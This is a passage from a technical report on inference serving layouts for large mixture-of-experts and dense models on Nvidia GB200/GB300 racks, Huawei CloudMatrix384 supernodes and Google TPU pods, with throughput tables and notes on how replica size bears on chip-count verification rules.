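| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

These throughput figures are input plus output tokens divided by the total number of prefill and decode GPUs, so they are not comparable with DeepSeek's figure of 1,850 output tokens per decode GPU.

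The rack has a large advantage only at intermediate speeds. At 25 tokens per second, a user waits 40 milliseconds for each token, which leaves plenty of time for communication. At 125 tokens per second, the wait is 8 milliseconds, but by Mazurek and Schreiber's formula, the expert traffic for 64 requests per GPU takes about 14 milliseconds over InfiniBand in an 18-node group. Over 900 GB/s links, it takes less than one millisecond. Multi-token prediction relaxes the limit, but traffic over InfiniBand would still take up most of the available time. At the highest speeds, there are so few requests that neither batching nor bandwidth matters much.

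DeepSeek ran wide expert parallelism on 144 GPUs over 50 GB/s links, so SemiAnalysis's conclusion that the technique "requires the rack-scale NVLink island" is too strong as a general claim. But DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens per second. An operator who wants to serve each user several times faster with large decode groups needs faster links.

DeepSeek's own formula for V4-Pro similarly implies that a 900 GB/s link can keep up with about 5,500 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the 5,000 trillion of dense 8-bit arithmetic that a GB200 GPU can perform. A 50 GB/s link can keep up with about 6% of that rate.

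Some of the rack's advantage comes from the larger groups that its links make practical. NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism* reports that groups of 32 GPUs achieved up to 1.8 times the throughput per GPU of groups of eight at 100 tokens per second per user. This is a vendor's result, but it is compatible with SemiAnalysis's finding that the rack had 2.2 times the throughput of B200 servers at that speed. NVIDIA also describes fitting R1's 256 experts on 64 of the 72 GPUs, with four experts per GPU at each layer. It chose 64 because 256 doesn't divide evenly by 72, although spare copies of experts, like SGLang's, would let one replica use the whole rack. NVIDIA gives no throughput for either layout.

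### How the best size depends on speed

SemiAnalysis tested many configurations of R1 on the GB200 rack and published the best ones for different speeds, six of which are in the table. The number of decode groups is the total number of decode GPUs divided by the number over which each set of experts is spread, both of which SemiAnalysis gives. The figures for requests per decode GPU are slightly too high because they include some requests that were still in prefill.

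| Tokens per second per user | Prefill GPUs | Decode groups | Total GPUs | Requests per decode GPU | Tokens per second per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 286 | 4 | 4 of 8 GPUs | 36 | 0.1 | 61 |
| 207 | 4 | 4 of 8 GPUs | 36 | 1.5 | 363 |
| 164 | 4 | 1 of 32 GPUs | 36 | 6 | 1,149 |
| 91 | 12 | 1 of 32 GPUs | 44 | 70 | 7,698 |
| 43 | 8 | 1 of 16 GPUs | 24 | 269 | 12,660 |
| 18 | 12 | 5 of 4 GPUs | 32 | 807 | 14,659 |

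No configuration uses more than 44 GPUs. At 164 tokens per second, two replicas of 36 GPUs would exactly fill the rack. At 286 tokens per second, one prefill group of four GPUs and one decode group of eight could answer requests, so the smallest working replica is 12 GPUs.

The best decode group is small at both ends of the table and large in the middle. Each additional request lengthens the decode step, so the operator has to keep the number of requests per GPU low to answer quickly. At 91 tokens per second, each GPU handles about 70 requests. Each expert would then get only about nine tokens per step in a group of four GPUs, compared with 70 in a group of 32.

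At 18 tokens per second, each GPU has about 800 requests, so even a group of four gives each expert about 100 tokens per step. A larger group would add communication and make the load harder to balance, for little gain. But no conversation in this test exceeds about 2,000 tokens, and with longer ones a larger group might be best at low speeds too.

At 286 tokens per second, each group of eight handles a single request, so there is no batch to enlarge. In a more extreme example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, a program called TileRT ran GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, at 340 tokens per second per user on one B200 server. The fastest earlier result, on a GB300 rack, was 181. Conventional serving software starts thousands of small programs on the GPU one after another, and at this speed the delays between them matter more than memory bandwidth. TileRT avoids most of those delays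 by running decode as one continuous program. It can handle only one request at a time on each server, so it suits a premium service better than ordinary traffic.

### Configurations for V4-Pro

On the same day as the R1 tests, SemiAnalysis measured V4-Pro on both racks with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. These tests didn't use multi-token prediction, which partly explains the lower speeds.

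| Rack | Tokens per second per user | Prefill GPUs | Decode GPUs | Total GPUs | Tokens per second per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 | 15 | 24 (3 groups of 8) | 8 (1 group) | 32 | 8,933 |
| GB200 | 24 | 8 (1 group) | 8 (1 group) | 16 | 3,148 |
| GB300 | 13 | 24 (3 groups of 8) | 8 (1 group) | 32 | 11,056 |
| GB300 | 26 | 28 | 32 (2 groups of 16) | 60 | 6,812 |
| GB300 | 37 | 4 (1 group) | 24, without expert parallelism | 28 | 1,920 |
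| GB300 | 73 | 4 (1 group) | 68, without expert parallelism | 72 | 139 |

The last configuration fills the rack with more than one replica. It handled 18 requests at a time without spreading the experts over a wide group. Its 68 decode GPUs were probably split into 17 groups of four, since four GB300s can hold the model, and each group would have handled about one request at a time.

Among the high-throughput configurations, the GB300 one with 60 GPUs is the closest to rack size. It contains two decode groups, so a working replica needs only part of it. SemiAnalysis attributes this configuration to the GB300's larger memory, which allows bigger prefill batches and so keeps more decode GPUs busy. At 27 tokens per second per user, the GB300 rack had 2.83 times the throughput per GPU of the GB200 rack, although the two have the same memory bandwidth and links. More memory lowers the minimum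 size of a replica, but here it made a larger configuration worthwhile.

Immature software may explain part of that gap. The model was about a month old at the time of the tests, and engineers were still changing how they divided it among GPUs. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that the best GB300 configurations for SGLang went from decode groups of 8 GPUs to groups of 16 within weeks. The number of prefill groups per decode group rose from 1–2 to 4–12.

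SemiAnalysis is independent of Nvidia, but Nvidia's engineers wrote many of the configurations it tested. The results are therefore a good guide to what the hardware can do after expert tuning, though not to how any company divides its racks in a live service.

### Coding agents and other large models

SemiAnalysis has since moved to a more realistic test called AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the median request to V4-Pro had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier turns, so the system can reuse its stored KV cache.

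One of the best GB200 configurations for this traffic has two prefill groups of eight GPUs and a decode group of 12, for a total of 28 GPUs. A comparable GB300 configuration has three prefill groups of eight and a decode group of 16, for a total of 40. Other GB300 configurations use decode groups of 32 at intermediate speeds. These sizes are close to those for R1, although V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters and the requests are far longer.

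On this test, SemiAnalysis found that B200 servers produced 14% more tokens per chip than the GB200 rack at 110 tokens per second per user. The GB300 rack, however, outperformed the B200s. At 96 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured about 103,000 tokens per second per chip on the rack and 42,000 on the B200s. Nearly all of these tokens were cached input. The GB200 and GB300 racks have identical links, so a large scale-up domain alone does not explain which system does best.

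A smaller model, MiniMax M3 with 432 billion parameters, performed best on two B300 GPUs. Quilici and colleagues give a reason that applies especially to agents. When each GPU handles attention for its own requests, it keeps its own KV cache, so if the next turn of a long session goes to a different GPU, that GPU has to process the entire conversation again. In one test on four GB200s, only 29% of the input came from the cache, although 96% could have, and throughput was 60% of that with ordinary tensor parallelism. Operators can reduce the problem by sending each session back to the same GPU, but that makes it harder to balance the load over a large group.

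Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a better candidate for large replicas. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take about 1,400 GB, nearly all the memory of a server with eight B200s, and SemiAnalysis found that the model did not fit on one. It did fit on a server with eight B300s, but the remaining memory held only 3.25 million tokens of KV cache. Throughput stopped improving beyond about eight simultaneous sessions because the server kept discarding cached conversations that it soon needed again. Adding GPUs to the replica would relieve this memory shortage.

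Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models in the same size range as Kimi K3. They cite no source for this, so it is weak evidence about how many chips the leading closed models need.

### When a configuration needs more than one rack

NVIDIA mentions vLLM configurations for V4 that use more than 100 GPUs, which would not fit in one 72-GPU rack. That total covers prefill and decode together, so a single decode group may still fit within one rack.

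The GB300 configurations described by Shan and colleagues suggest that a replica could need more than one rack. If an operator ran twelve prefill groups of four GPUs each for every 16-GPU decode group, the total would be 64 GPUs, which fits in one 72-GPU rack. With eight GPUs in each prefill group, the total would be 112, too many for one rack. CoreWeave lent the team two racks, but Shan and colleagues do not say how they split the groups between the racks.

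Prefill and decode can run in different racks with little loss of performance. A single 50 GB/s link could transfer DeepSeek-V3's KV cache for a 4,096-token prompt in about 6 milliseconds. In the B200 tests of R1, prefill and decode also ran on separate servers, which reached 87% of the rack's throughput at 25 tokens per second per user.

Prefill groups can also be much smaller than the 32 GPUs that DeepSeek used. vLLM reports a peak of about 22,000 input tokens per second per GPU for R1 with the experts spread over only two GB300s. SGLang reached about 6,300 per GPU on a group of 32 H100s. The newer chip and the 4-bit weights account for much of the difference, but two GPUs are evidently enough for efficient prefill.

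All the decode groups with published throughput therefore fit inside one rack, most with GPUs left over. A verification rule that permitted one NVL72 as a capped pod would let developers serve these models efficiently, though they could also use the rack for training.

### The racks after the GB300

Nvidia began shipping its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. It still has 72 GPU packages, but each has twice the link bandwidth of a GB200 GPU. The table's entries for later systems come from *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), which combines Nvidia's announcements with its own estimates.

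| System | GPU packages in one scale-up domain | Racks | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 1 | In use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1 | Shipping |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 72 | 1 | Planned |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 | 1 | Planned |
| Rubin Ultra NVL288 | 288 | 2 | Expected by the analysts |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 | 8 | Planned, probably in small numbers for testing |
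| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 | 8 | Years away, and likely to change |

Heise's *Kyber Rack* puts Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027. AMD is preparing a competing 72-GPU system, the MI455X UALoE72, and has promised to submit results to SemiAnalysis before the end of 2026.

The name NVL576 has changed meaning. When Data Center Dynamics reported on it in March 2025, it referred to a single rack with 576 dies, four in each of 144 packages. In the 2026 plans, it refers to 576 packages in eight racks. A rule that listed permitted systems by name could therefore have allowed four times as many GPU packages as intended.

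NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 rack when serving V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis has not yet reviewed this result. Throughput falls steeply at high speeds (for R1 on the GB200, by 85% between 91 and 164 tokens per second), so a comparison near the older system's limit can produce a very large ratio. In CoreWeave's early measurements for R1, Vera Rubin had 5.4 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis has not verified that result either.

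Larger domains don't necessarily lead to larger replicas. On the GB200, the best configurations for R1 used decode groups of at most 32 GPUs, though 72 were available. Newer chips have more memory and bandwidth, so fewer of them can do the same work. One Vera Rubin configuration in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* serves a smaller model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on eight GPUs, with two prefill groups of two and a decode group of four. Much larger models could increase the number of GPUs per replica again.

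Nvidia is also preparing to spread decode itself over more than one rack. Its Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 smaller chips with very fast on-chip memory. Peddie reports in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* that it is now in full production. Patel and colleagues describe a design in which the GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack compute attention and the LPX chips compute the experts. Token data would travel between the GPUs and the LPX chips over Ethernet at every MoE layer. The decode group would therefore extend beyond the 72-GPU domain, and a full rack of each kind would bring the count to 328 chips.

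## Huawei CloudMatrix384 and its 160-chip decode instance

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 chips in one scale-up domain, more than five times as many as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Huawei calls such a system a supernode or SuperPoD, and a deployment unit an instance. Its published decode instances range from 64 chips to the entire machine. The best-documented one serves DeepSeek-R1 on 160 chips.

### The machine

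*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 48 servers, each with eight Ascend 910C chips and four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs, for a total of 384 chips and 192 CPUs. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold switches. A network called the Unified Bus connects every chip and CPU to all the others. Each server has as much bandwidth to the switches as it has internally, so a chip loses less than 3% of its bandwidth when it communicates with another server, compared with almost 90% for an H100.

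Huawei's xDeepServe team (2025) reports in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* that such links run at 400 GB per second. That is slightly slower than an H100's NVLink, but the links connect all 384 chips instead of eight. The team gives the chips' combined memory only as "several terabytes", which must be an understatement. In one of its tests, 480 dies each needed a copy of DeepSeek's attention weights, about 11 GB. Those copies alone would fill 5 TB, and the KV cache for the test's 46,080 conversations would eventually take at least as much again.

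Zuo and colleagues also measured how long expert traffic takes. With the experts spread over 256 devices and each device sending 128 tokens, one dispatch and one combine together took 301 microseconds on CloudMatrix384 and 554 on H800s. A device on Huawei's machine was a single die, half of a chip, so each chip moved twice as many tokens as an H800 in slightly more than half the time. With only eight devices, the Huawei figure was 234 microseconds, so spreading the experts over 32 times as many dies made communication only 29% slower.

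### Why Huawei joins so many chips

Zuo and colleagues report throughput both per chip and per unit of arithmetic, and the ratio implies that an Ascend 910C performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion by the same calculation, and a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack performs 5,000 trillion. The 384 Ascend chips reach a total of about 577,000 trillion, 60% more than the 72 GPUs in the GB200 rack.

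Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told the business news service Yicai that supernodes and clusters were the only way to overcome the limits of China's chip manufacturing (*Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, Yicai Global). In September 2025, he said Huawei aims to meet demand with the manufacturing processes that are "practically available to the Chinese mainland". He has also acknowledged that a single Ascend chip still lags behind Nvidia's (*China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, Yicai Global).

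Using more chips makes up for weaker ones only if the chips can work together efficiently, which is why Huawei invested so heavily in the network. A limit on the number of chips would be much stricter for Huawei's customers than for Nvidia's, because it takes about 333 Ascend 910Cs to match the 8-bit arithmetic throughput of 100 GB200 GPUs.

The need to serve one large model did not determine the machine's size. Zuo and colleagues note that the initial design predates the widespread use of MoE models. They argue for large supernodes partly because a larger share of the chips can be allocated to jobs. They used records of real jobs to simulate requests for blocks of chips that must be in the same supernode. With an average block of about 10 chips, a 384-chip supernode had over 94% of its chips allocated, compared with less than 91% for a 224-chip supernode. When the average block rose to 11.3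 chips, allocation in the 224-chip supernode fell below 85%.

Switches also cost the same per chip at 192, 288 and 384 chips, so Huawei saves nothing per chip by building a smaller supernode of the same design. A customer can therefore have good reason to buy a 384-chip supernode even if every job on it needs only a few dozen chips.

### How DeepSeek-R1 is divided among the chips

Zuo and colleagues describe CloudMatrix-Infer, a serving system that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Each Ascend 910C package contains two dies, which the software treats as separate devices.

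| | Prefill instance | Decode instance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 16 | 160 |
| Dies | 32 | 320 |
| Expert parallelism | EP32 | EP320 |
| Experts per die in each layer | 10 | 1 |
| Routed experts in each layer | 256 | 256 |
| Spare copies of routed experts | 32 | 32 |
| Copies of the shared expert | 32 | 32 |

The two instances hold the same 320 experts and copies per layer, but the decode instance spreads them over ten times as many dies to shorten each decode step.

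DeepSeek's decode unit of December 2024 was also EP320, but it had 320 GPUs. Huawei's has 160 chips, because this report counts packages and each Huawei package holds two dies. Using the EP number as a chip count would overstate the size of Huawei's instance by a factor of two.

The smallest group that can answer a request is one prefill instance and one decode instance, or 176 chips, which happens to match the total for DeepSeek's layout of March 2025. One decode instance leaves 224 of the machine's 384 chips free, enough for 14 prefill instances. Two decode instances would leave room for four prefill instances.

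Zuo and colleagues used 256 chips for their evaluation, with one decode instance and six prefill instances. That is close to the right ratio for DeepSeek's own traffic, which had about 1.6 uncached input tokens for every output token. At the measured rates, Huawei's decode instance produces about 311,000 tokens per second and a prefill instance processes about 90,000, so that traffic would require 5.4 prefill instances per decode instance. Fourteen prefill instances would suit traffic with about 4.1 uncached input tokens per output token. Huawei expects operators to adjust the ratio as their traffic changes.

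Zuo and colleagues transfer the KV cache from prefill to decode over CloudMatrix384's second, conventional network, which also connects the system to other supernodes.

The Unified Bus is still useful in prefill. CloudMatrix-Infer pools the memory attached to the CPUs and stores the KV cache of earlier prompts there, where any chip can read it. A shared pool avoids the cache losses that slowed coding agents on Nvidia hardware, so it removes one reason to keep replicas small. When 90% of a prompt was already in the pool, the first token arrived 59% sooner than without caching. Reading the pool over the Unified Bus gave up to 1.52 times the prefill throughput of reading it over the data centre's general-purpose network.

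### Throughput

Huawei reports a headline prefill speed of 6,688 tokens per second per chip for prompts of about 4,000 tokens, assuming the load is perfectly balanced across the experts. Without that assumption, Zuo and colleagues measured 5,655, which is 10% less than SGLang's 6,288 on H100s.

Measured decode throughput was 1,943 tokens per second per chip at 49.4 milliseconds per token. That is 5% more than DeepSeek's live service achieved on H800s and 11% less than SGLang's adjusted result on H100s. Throughput depends heavily on how fast each user's answer must arrive. The last column in the table below divides the requests on all 160 chips by 32, as in the earlier formula for tokens per expert.

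| Limit per token | Measured time per token | Requests per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Requests per expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ms | 49.4 ms | 96 | 1,943 | 480 |
| 30 ms | 24.6 ms | 24 | 974 | 120 |
| 15 ms | 14.9 ms | 8 | 538 | 40 |

At 15 milliseconds per token, a user receives about 67 tokens per second, and each chip produces 28% as many tokens as it does at 50 milliseconds. With shorter conversations (1,024-token prompts and 1,024-token answers), a chip could handle 128 requests at once and produce 2,733 tokens per second.

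Zuo and colleagues emphasize throughput per unit of arithmetic, on which their system ranks first in both prefill and decode. This measure is reasonable for prefill, but memory usually limits decode speed, so dividing by the arithmetic rate favours chips with less arithmetic capacity for the same memory bandwidth. For decode, Zuo and colleagues also assume that the model accepts 70% of the extra tokens it drafts. All the figures come from Huawei and SiliconFlow, which helped build the software. Like the SGLang team, the two companies measured prefill and decode separately.

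Splitting each batch in two to hide communication raised decode throughput on CloudMatrix384 by only 6% to 9%, compared with about 25% for SGLang at its largest batch size. The gain was smaller because communication takes less time over CloudMatrix384's faster links.

### xDeepServe, from 64 chips to 384

Huawei Cloud uses a system called xDeepServe to serve models to its customers on CloudMatrix384. The xDeepServe team lists DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax among the models it serves, and describes three layouts in detail.

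| Layout | Decode chips | Where prefill runs | Prompt and answer, in tokens | Time per token | Tokens per second per chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production example | 64 | 4 instances of 16 chips | 13,000 and 2,100 on average | 34.8 ms | |
| Peak test | 144 | On the same chips, before decode | 2,000 and 2,000 | 50 ms | 2,400 |
| Separate attention and experts | 384 | On other servers | 2,000 and 2,000 | 49 ms | 2,400 |

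The 384-chip layout uses the whole machine for a single decode instance of DeepSeek's model. Of its 768 dies, 288 (144 chips) hold only experts. The other 480 (240 chips) compute attention and store the KV cache. At every MoE layer, the attention dies send their tokens to the expert dies and receive the results.

Huawei separates attention from the experts because their workloads grow differently. The experts' work depends on the number of tokens in the batch, while attention's work also increases with the length of each conversation. An operator can therefore add attention chips for longer conversations without adding more copies of the experts. The attention dies form three groups of 160 that take turns using the experts, so two groups can compute attention while the experts process the third group's tokens.

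This layout produced no more tokens per chip than the 144-chip one, with prompts and answers of the same length and nearly the same time per token. CloudMatrix-Infer came close to both on 160 chips, with 2,360 tokens per second per chip for prompts of 2,048 tokens and shorter answers, even though it assumed a lower acceptance rate for drafted tokens. The larger layout probably did no better because its experts serve only one attention group at a time. Each group has 15,360 requests, or 480 per expert, the same as in the 160-chip instance. The larger layout is better suited to long conversations and may do better with them, but the published test used short ones.

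A working replica of this kind extends beyond the supernode because prefill runs on other servers. With one prefill instance of the usual 16 chips, it would have 400 chips, more than the 352 GPUs in DeepSeek's first layout.

The production example is much smaller, with 128 chips split between one decode instance of 64 and four prefill instances of 16 each. Three such deployments would fit in one CloudMatrix384. The decode instance needs only one prefill instance to answer requests, so the smallest working replica has 80 chips. Each decode die holds at least two routed experts per layer. Users receive about 29 tokens per second. The team presents this as a representative production setup, so it is better evidence of normal practice than the 384-chip test.

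xDeepServe also runs some of its prefill on older Ascend 910B servers, outside the supernode. These send the KV cache to the decode chips over conventional networks, and the team reports that this is fast enough to meet its response-time targets for DeepSeek and Kimi K2. Huawei Cloud thus already splits replicas between a tightly connected decode group and prefill servers with much slower links to it. A capped pod would require the same kind of split.

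The team also describes several problems that get worse as a decode group grows. In large deployments, a pause on one die could hold up the other dies at the first MoE layer for more than 100 milliseconds, twice the time a user normally waits for a token. One cause was Python, the serving software's programming language, which pauses at unpredictable times to clear unused memory. The engineers now trigger this cleanup at set intervals.

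Demand for experts was also uneven. In one layer of DeepSeek-R1, the busiest expert received 30 times the average number of tokens. In a test with 288 dies, copying popular experts and spreading their load cut the time for each pass through the model by more than 40%.

Failures were harder to contain. At first, whenever a chip failed, the team restarted an entire cluster of four prefill instances and one decode instance. It later developed a way to keep the decode instance running on fewer dies by removing spare copies of experts. A replica can therefore shrink while in service, so an inspector might count fewer chips than the operator declared without anything being wrong.

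### Larger successors

Huawei's next supernodes are several times larger. At the event in September 2025, Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, with 15,488. The systems Huawei has brought out since then have fewer chips. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (Dong and Bai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei presented a supernode with up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, compared with 1,024 in the previous generation. Heute's *Huawei zeigt KI-Supercomputer mit 4.096 Prozessoren* calls it the Atlas 960E SuperPoD.

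The table combines these chip counts with published system specifications. The specifications for the systems announced in 2025 come from Wccftech, and those for the newest system come from TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

| System | Maximum chips | 8-bit arithmetic, PFLOPS | Memory | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
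| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | about 577 | over 10 TB | In use |
| Ascend 950 supernode | 1,024 | | | In use |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 8,000 | 1,152 TB | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 4,096 | 8,000 | 1,000 TB | First chips due in early 2027 |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 30,000 | | Announced in 2025 |

The 1,024-chip system may be a smaller version of the Atlas 950, since Techzine reported that Huawei planned variants with 8 to 1,024 chips alongside the full-size machine. Huawei Cloud scheduled its Ascend 950 cluster service to start on 30 September 2026 in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

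The Atlas 960E matches the Atlas 950's arithmetic throughput with half as many chips, so even Huawei does not need ever more chips to increase computing power. In Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*, chairman David Wang says that the Atlas 960E can train and serve models of up to 10 trillion parameters. The weights of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take 10 TB in 8-bit form. Each Atlas 960E chip has about 244 GB of memory, so 41 chips, or 1% of the machine, could hold them. An operator would use more chips than that to serve the model efficiently, but could still fit many replicas in one supernode.

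Huawei's announcements give the performance of whole machines but not the size of a serving instance. Wccftech lists 19.6 million tokens per second for inference on the Atlas 950, or about 2,400 per chip, but that total could come from one instance or a hundred. The largest instance xDeepServe describes, with 384 chips, would take up 38% of a 1,024-chip supernode and 9% of an Atlas 960E. The 64-chip decode instance in its production example would take up 6% and 2%.

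## Serving on slices of a Google TPU pod

A pod of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, joins up to 9,216 chips in one scale-up domain, 128 times as many as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. No published serving layout comes close to filling a pod. The best-documented case used 64 chips of an older generation, and the first independent benchmark of Ironwood appears to have used four.

### How an operator divides a pod

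Operators rarely give a whole pod to one job. They allocate a slice of the size they want and run it as what Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* calls "a single unified machine".

Each Ironwood chip links directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional torus, a grid that wraps around at its edges. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that the basic unit is a rack-sized cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, and that optical switches join cubes into larger slices by redirecting light with mirrors. The pod's operator can therefore change the size of a slice without rewiring. According to ServeTheHome (2026), Google said at the 2026 Hot Chips conference that the switches in a newer pod of 9,600 chips can create slices of any size or shape.

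Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists each chip's link bandwidth as 1,200 GB per second in total, or 600 GB per second in each direction. That is two thirds of the bandwidth of a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack, and data for a distant chip has to pass through other chips. But the links extend across the whole pod. The table shows common slices, with memory calculated at 192 GB per chip.

| Slice | Chips | Servers | Memory | Share of a full pod |
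| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 TB | 0.04% |
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 TB | 0.09% |
| 2 × 2 × 4 | 16 | 4 | 3.1 TB | 0.2% |
| 2 × 4 × 4 | 32 | 8 | 6.1 TB | 0.3% |
| 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 16 | 12.3 TB | 0.7% |
| 4 × 4 × 8 | 128 | 32 | 24.6 TB | 1.4% |

The smallest slice could hold DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of weights, with about 100 GB to spare. A 1.6-trillion-parameter model in 8-bit form would need the 16-chip slice, because eight chips could barely hold the weights, if at all. The pod is hundreds of times larger than needed to hold the weights of any open-weight model discussed so far, so we can infer almost nothing about the size of a replica from the size of the pod.

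Pod size also doesn't indicate whether the chips are training or serving a model. The same 9,216 chips could run one training job or 2,304 four-chip replicas. Google announced Ironwood in pods of 256 and 9,216 chips. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* took the smaller pod to be for inference and the larger one for training, but allowed that a very large inference job could run on the larger. Google's announcement, *Ironwood*, recommends the larger pod for both training and inference. Google (2025) also told engineers that the chip is capable of large-scale pre-training and optimized for serving.

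### PaLM 540B on 64 chips

The fullest published account of serving a very large model on TPUs is *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, November 2022). It describes running Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 64 TPU v4 chips, 1/64 of a full 4,096-chip v4 pod. PaLM is a dense model, meaning every token uses all the weights, so there were no experts to distribute. The team used tensor parallelism across all 64 chips.

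Each chip had 32 GiB of memory. The team enlarged the model to about 558 billion parameters so that its attention heads would divide evenly among the chips. At that size, the weights alone need 17 chips in 8-bit form or 33 in 16-bit form. The team used 64 mostly for speed. Each chip reads its memory at 1,200 GB per second, so 17 chips would take 27 milliseconds to read the 8-bit weights for each token, while 64 chips take about 7.

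Adding chips only helps if communication doesn't cancel the gain. The simplest form of tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix along one dimension, into strips. If *b* is the number of tokens in the batch, *E* the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and *n* the number of chips, Pope and colleagues derive

communication time = 2*bE* / bandwidth

which does not fall as *n* rises. Splitting the matrix along both dimensions, so that each chip holds a roughly square block, gives

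communication time = 8*bE* / (√*n* × bandwidth)

for the usual layer proportions. The two are equal at 16 chips. At 64 chips the square blocks halve the communication time, and at 256, the largest number the team tested, they would cut it to a quarter. This is why Pope and colleagues could keep reducing latency well past the size of a single server.

Decode always used the square blocks, while prefill used them for small batches but not large ones. With enough prompt tokens, the intermediate results become larger than the weights, and it takes less time to leave the results in place and send the weights between chips. Communication time then grows with the square root of the number of tokens instead of in direct proportion. For the layer that Pope and colleagues use as an example, the calculated communication times of the two methods are equal at 16,384 tokens, or eight prompts of 2,048 tokens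 each. Decode never reaches that number, since even 512 simultaneous requests add only 512 tokens per step.

The table gives the team's results for two goals. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that the model used. The last column is calculated from the batch sizes and times.

| Goal and phase | Requests in the batch | Weights | Time | Utilization | Tokens per second per chip |
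| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low latency, prefill | 1 | 8-bit | 0.29 s for 2,048 tokens | 43% | 110 |
| Low latency, decode | 64 | 8-bit | 1.82 s for 64 tokens | 14% | 35 |
| High throughput, prefill | 512 | 16-bit | 85.2 s for 2,048 tokens | 76% | 192 |
| High throughput, decode | 512 | 16-bit | 6.0 s for 64 tokens | 33% | 85 |

Users received a token about every 29 milliseconds in the low-latency setup and every 94 milliseconds in the high-throughput setup, where each chip produced 2.4 times as many tokens. Pope and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 1,920 tokens of stored conversation history, which took 1.9 seconds to read a 64-token message and write a 64-token reply.

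The team stored the weights in the same arrangement for both prefill methods and for decode, so one replica was a single group of 64 chips that could switch between them. Pope and colleagues also mention using a prefill server that takes one prompt at a time and feeds a decode server running a batch of 64. This setup, called prefill-decode disaggregation, would have taken 128 chips with the layouts in the table.

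Splitting PaLM's attention by heads would have put a full copy of the KV cache on every chip, as it would with DeepSeek's model. Pope and colleagues instead gave each chip the cache for its own share of the requests, another technique that DeepSeek later used. At a batch size of 128, this raised the longest context that would fit on 64 chips from 660 tokens to 43,000.

For the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, the best low-latency setup used 16 chips. For high throughput, prefill did best on 32 chips and decode on 8.

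Pope and colleagues compared their system with published results for FasterTransformer, Nvidia's serving software at the time, on a model of similar size. Splitting each matrix 32 ways instead of 16 cut FasterTransformer's peak utilization on GPUs from 46% to 33%. The TPU system reached 44% with a 64-way split. The team credited its square blocks and the TPU's larger high-speed network, but the effects of the two can't be separated because the systems ran on different chips.

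The 64-chip figure is now mainly of historical interest. Three Ironwood chips could hold the same 8-bit weights, and eleven have as much memory bandwidth as 64 TPU v4 chips. Pope and colleagues expected the next gains in cost and latency to come from models that use fewer weights per token.

### Google's chips for inference

For its eighth TPU generation, Google designed separate chips for training and serving. The table combines specifications from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) with pod sizes and availability from Google Cloud and ServeTheHome.

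| Chip | Chips per pod | Memory per chip | Main purpose according to Google | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 32 GiB | | Older generation |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 192 GB | Training and serving | Available |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | 216 GB | Large-scale pre-training | Announced |
| TPU 8i | 1,152 (up to 1,024 active) | 288 GB | Serving and post-training | Announced |

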